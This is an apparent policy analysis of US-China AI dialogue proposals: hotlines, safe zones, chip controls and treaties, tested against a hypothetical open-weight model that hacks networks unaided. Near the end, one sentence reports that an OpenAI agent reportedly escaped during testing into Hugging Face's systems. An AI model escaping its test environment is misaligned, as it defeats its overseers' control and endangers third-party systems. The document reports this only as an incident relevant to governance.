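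*AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, an American think tank that favours limited government, is less hostile to talks. It supports a hotline and voluntary norms but opposes anything enforceable, arguing that an agreement holds back the side that honours it and benefits a side that cheats. Its examples are the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan pulled out of the treaty in 1934 and built freely, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. R Street adds that AI has nothing like a battleship's tonnage for inspectors to measure.

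The naval example is weaker than it looks. The treaty limited Japan to a smaller fleet than America's and required two years' notice to withdraw. By 1934 the United States had not built up to its own limits, so Congress's reluctance to pay for ships held the US navy back more than the treaty did. The biological example is much stronger because the cheating stayed hidden.

RealClearWire accepts that Beijing cannot be trusted, but argues that the alternative to shared rules is no rules, which favours neither side. R Street could answer that having no rules is better than having rules that only one side obeys. Which of them is right depends largely on whether inspectors could detect cheating, and that varies greatly between commitments.

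### What Chinese scholars want

At Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026, Xue Lan proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work together despite other disputes between their governments. According to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, 2026), the zones would cover safety technology, mutual recognition of standards, protocols that let systems work together, and shared monitoring of risks. Xue, who heads the institute, also wanted the two countries to help poorer countries with AI.

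*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several other plans from May. Xiao Qian called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on testing, common terminology and joint rehearsals of an AI crisis. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the nuclear promise to Britain, France and Russia. He would also add detailed red lines, because he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

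Much of this resembles what Singer or Sheehan propose. The clearest disagreement is over chips, which nearly all the American authors want to keep out of the talks. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept export controls out of the September session. But Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Its three authors do not expect Washington to lift the controls all at once, and predict step-by-step talks on specific technical issues.

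Chinese scholars also worry about who will write the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants to exchange testing methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept being "folded passively into" frameworks that Washington defines alone. She has some grounds for concern, as the Fudan paper quotes Bessent as wanting to put "U.S. values" into AI practices and "roll those out to the world". Cai also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, and wants developing countries to have a say.

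An earlier paper from the same Fudan University centre, *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), divides the work differently from Xue. It proposes that the United States and China use their own talks for crises, military AI and misuse, and leave the fair sharing of AI's benefits to wider international bodies. This is probably more practical, because Washington has shown little interest in discussing aid with Beijing. None of these scholars proposes a cap on AI training.

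### One model released, another held back

A hypothetical case shows how the plans differ in practice. A Chinese company publishes an open-weight model. Within three days, thousands of people have downloaded it, and security researchers have found that it can break into an ordinary company's network without human help. An American laboratory has tested but not released a stronger model. The US government knows about the American model, and the Chinese government suspects that it exists.

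| Proposal | First week | First year | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | Specialists call each other and compare what the Chinese model can do | They work out why its developer's tests missed the danger, and study safeguards for open models | Another company can publish a similar model |
| Crisis mechanism | One government sends an alert | Negotiators decide which hacking abilities should rule out release | They cannot agree whether a red line covers having such a model or only releasing it |
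| Limits from a longer lead | Washington warns Beijing about criminals and tightens chip controls | The American lead grows, and talks on limits wait | Chip controls do not affect copies that people already have |
| Treaty | Both governments halt large training runs | Inspectors register chips and move them to monitored sites | People can still run the Chinese model on unmonitored chips |
| No deal | Officials talk, and each country protects its own networks | Both countries keep building | Nobody slows the next release, and each side assumes the worst of the other |
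| Safe zones | Researchers share data on attacks | They develop a test that both countries recognise | Beijing asks for chips, while Washington asks for limits on open models |

No plan could recall the Chinese model, and the small groups of chips that the treaty leaves unmonitored might be enough to run it. The treaty would have prevented this case only if it had taken effect before the company trained the model.

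The most useful work in the first week would be repairing software, and the stronger American model would be the best tool for finding the flaws. Suppose it finds 1,000 flaws in programs that both countries use, and the public Chinese model can exploit 600 of them. If engineers can repair 100 a week, they need ten weeks to repair them all. But if they test which flaws the Chinese model can exploit and repair those first, the 600 are fixed in six weeks.

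Chinese hospitals would also benefit, because they would receive the same software updates. Washington could therefore help China without giving it the American model, which Triolo calls "politically radioactive". But every repair also closes a way into foreign networks, so American intelligence agencies might want to keep some flaws secret.

A catch-up period would work much better for the American model than for the Chinese one. Washington could hold back the American model until the repairs were done. MacCarthy (2026) says in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* that American authorities already use export controls to decide which models the public gets. The Chinese company would have had to wait before publishing its model, because no one can delay the release of files that thousands of people already have.

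The crisis mechanism would have a different timing problem. Logogram's design would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state, but if someone used the Chinese model to break into an American bank, investigators might need weeks to find out whether a criminal gang or a government ministry was responsible. An official who waited for the answer would call far too late. EconoTimes notes that the two governments have not said publicly what would happen after an alert on the real channel.

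Washington would also have to decide whether to tell Beijing about the stronger model. Telling Beijing would reduce the chance of a nasty surprise, but could speed up the race. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Chinese security companies complained that they had no comparable tools and looked for ways to build them. But the model might not stay secret for long, because Beijing could trace a wave of software repairs to it.

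Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the skill to test models, authority over national security and access to the top leaders. This would hinder every plan that needs joint action, and officials in both capitals might spend much of the first week working out who was in charge.

The case need not end in hostility. Tsinghua University's CISS describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and an open Chinese model helped contain it.

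### Do small steps lead to binding rules?

The most and least ambitious plans would begin in much the same way. MIRI, which does not expect governments to go straight to its treaty, would start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, while each country tracked its own chips. The two countries would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after these steps.

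MacCarthy and Schonander also accept that the two countries might eventually agree on red lines, once regular contact has rebuilt a minimum of trust. R Street agrees that talks can lead to binding rules, so it wants to prevent that.

McGuire doubts that talking will change much. He points out that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within a year, the two countries had agreed on a small step, the hotline, and a binding treaty, the partial test ban. The two agreements came less than two months apart, so the hotline can hardly have built the trust needed for the treaty.

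The aftermath of the test ban supports a gloomier view. Once the explosions had moved underground, the public worried less about fallout, and governments faced less pressure to stop testing altogether. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after the treaty. Countries did not sign a comprehensive ban until 33 years later, and it has never come into force. A hotline for AI could similarly reduce the pressure for further agreements if the two presidents used it as proof that they had dealt with the danger.

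The short record on AI is mixed. The Geneva talks took place in May 2024 and, according to the Chinese experts' newsletter, produced the promise on nuclear weapons made in Lima six months later. But the promise led to nothing further before Mythos alarmed both governments.

Small steps seem more likely to lead to further agreements if each one produces something the next one needs. If the two governments gave each other advance notice of training runs for a year, they would have a list of runs and their sizes that they could use to set a cap, whereas a year of exchanging views might produce only meeting minutes. One contributor to ChinaFile suggests an early agreement to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Even if no other agreement followed, the screening could help keep a terrorist from making a virus that an AI model had helped to design.

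Gradual progress is also a bigger disadvantage with AI than it was with nuclear tests. If the two governments spend five years building trust before they negotiate a cap, they will have to look for much smaller training runs than they would today.
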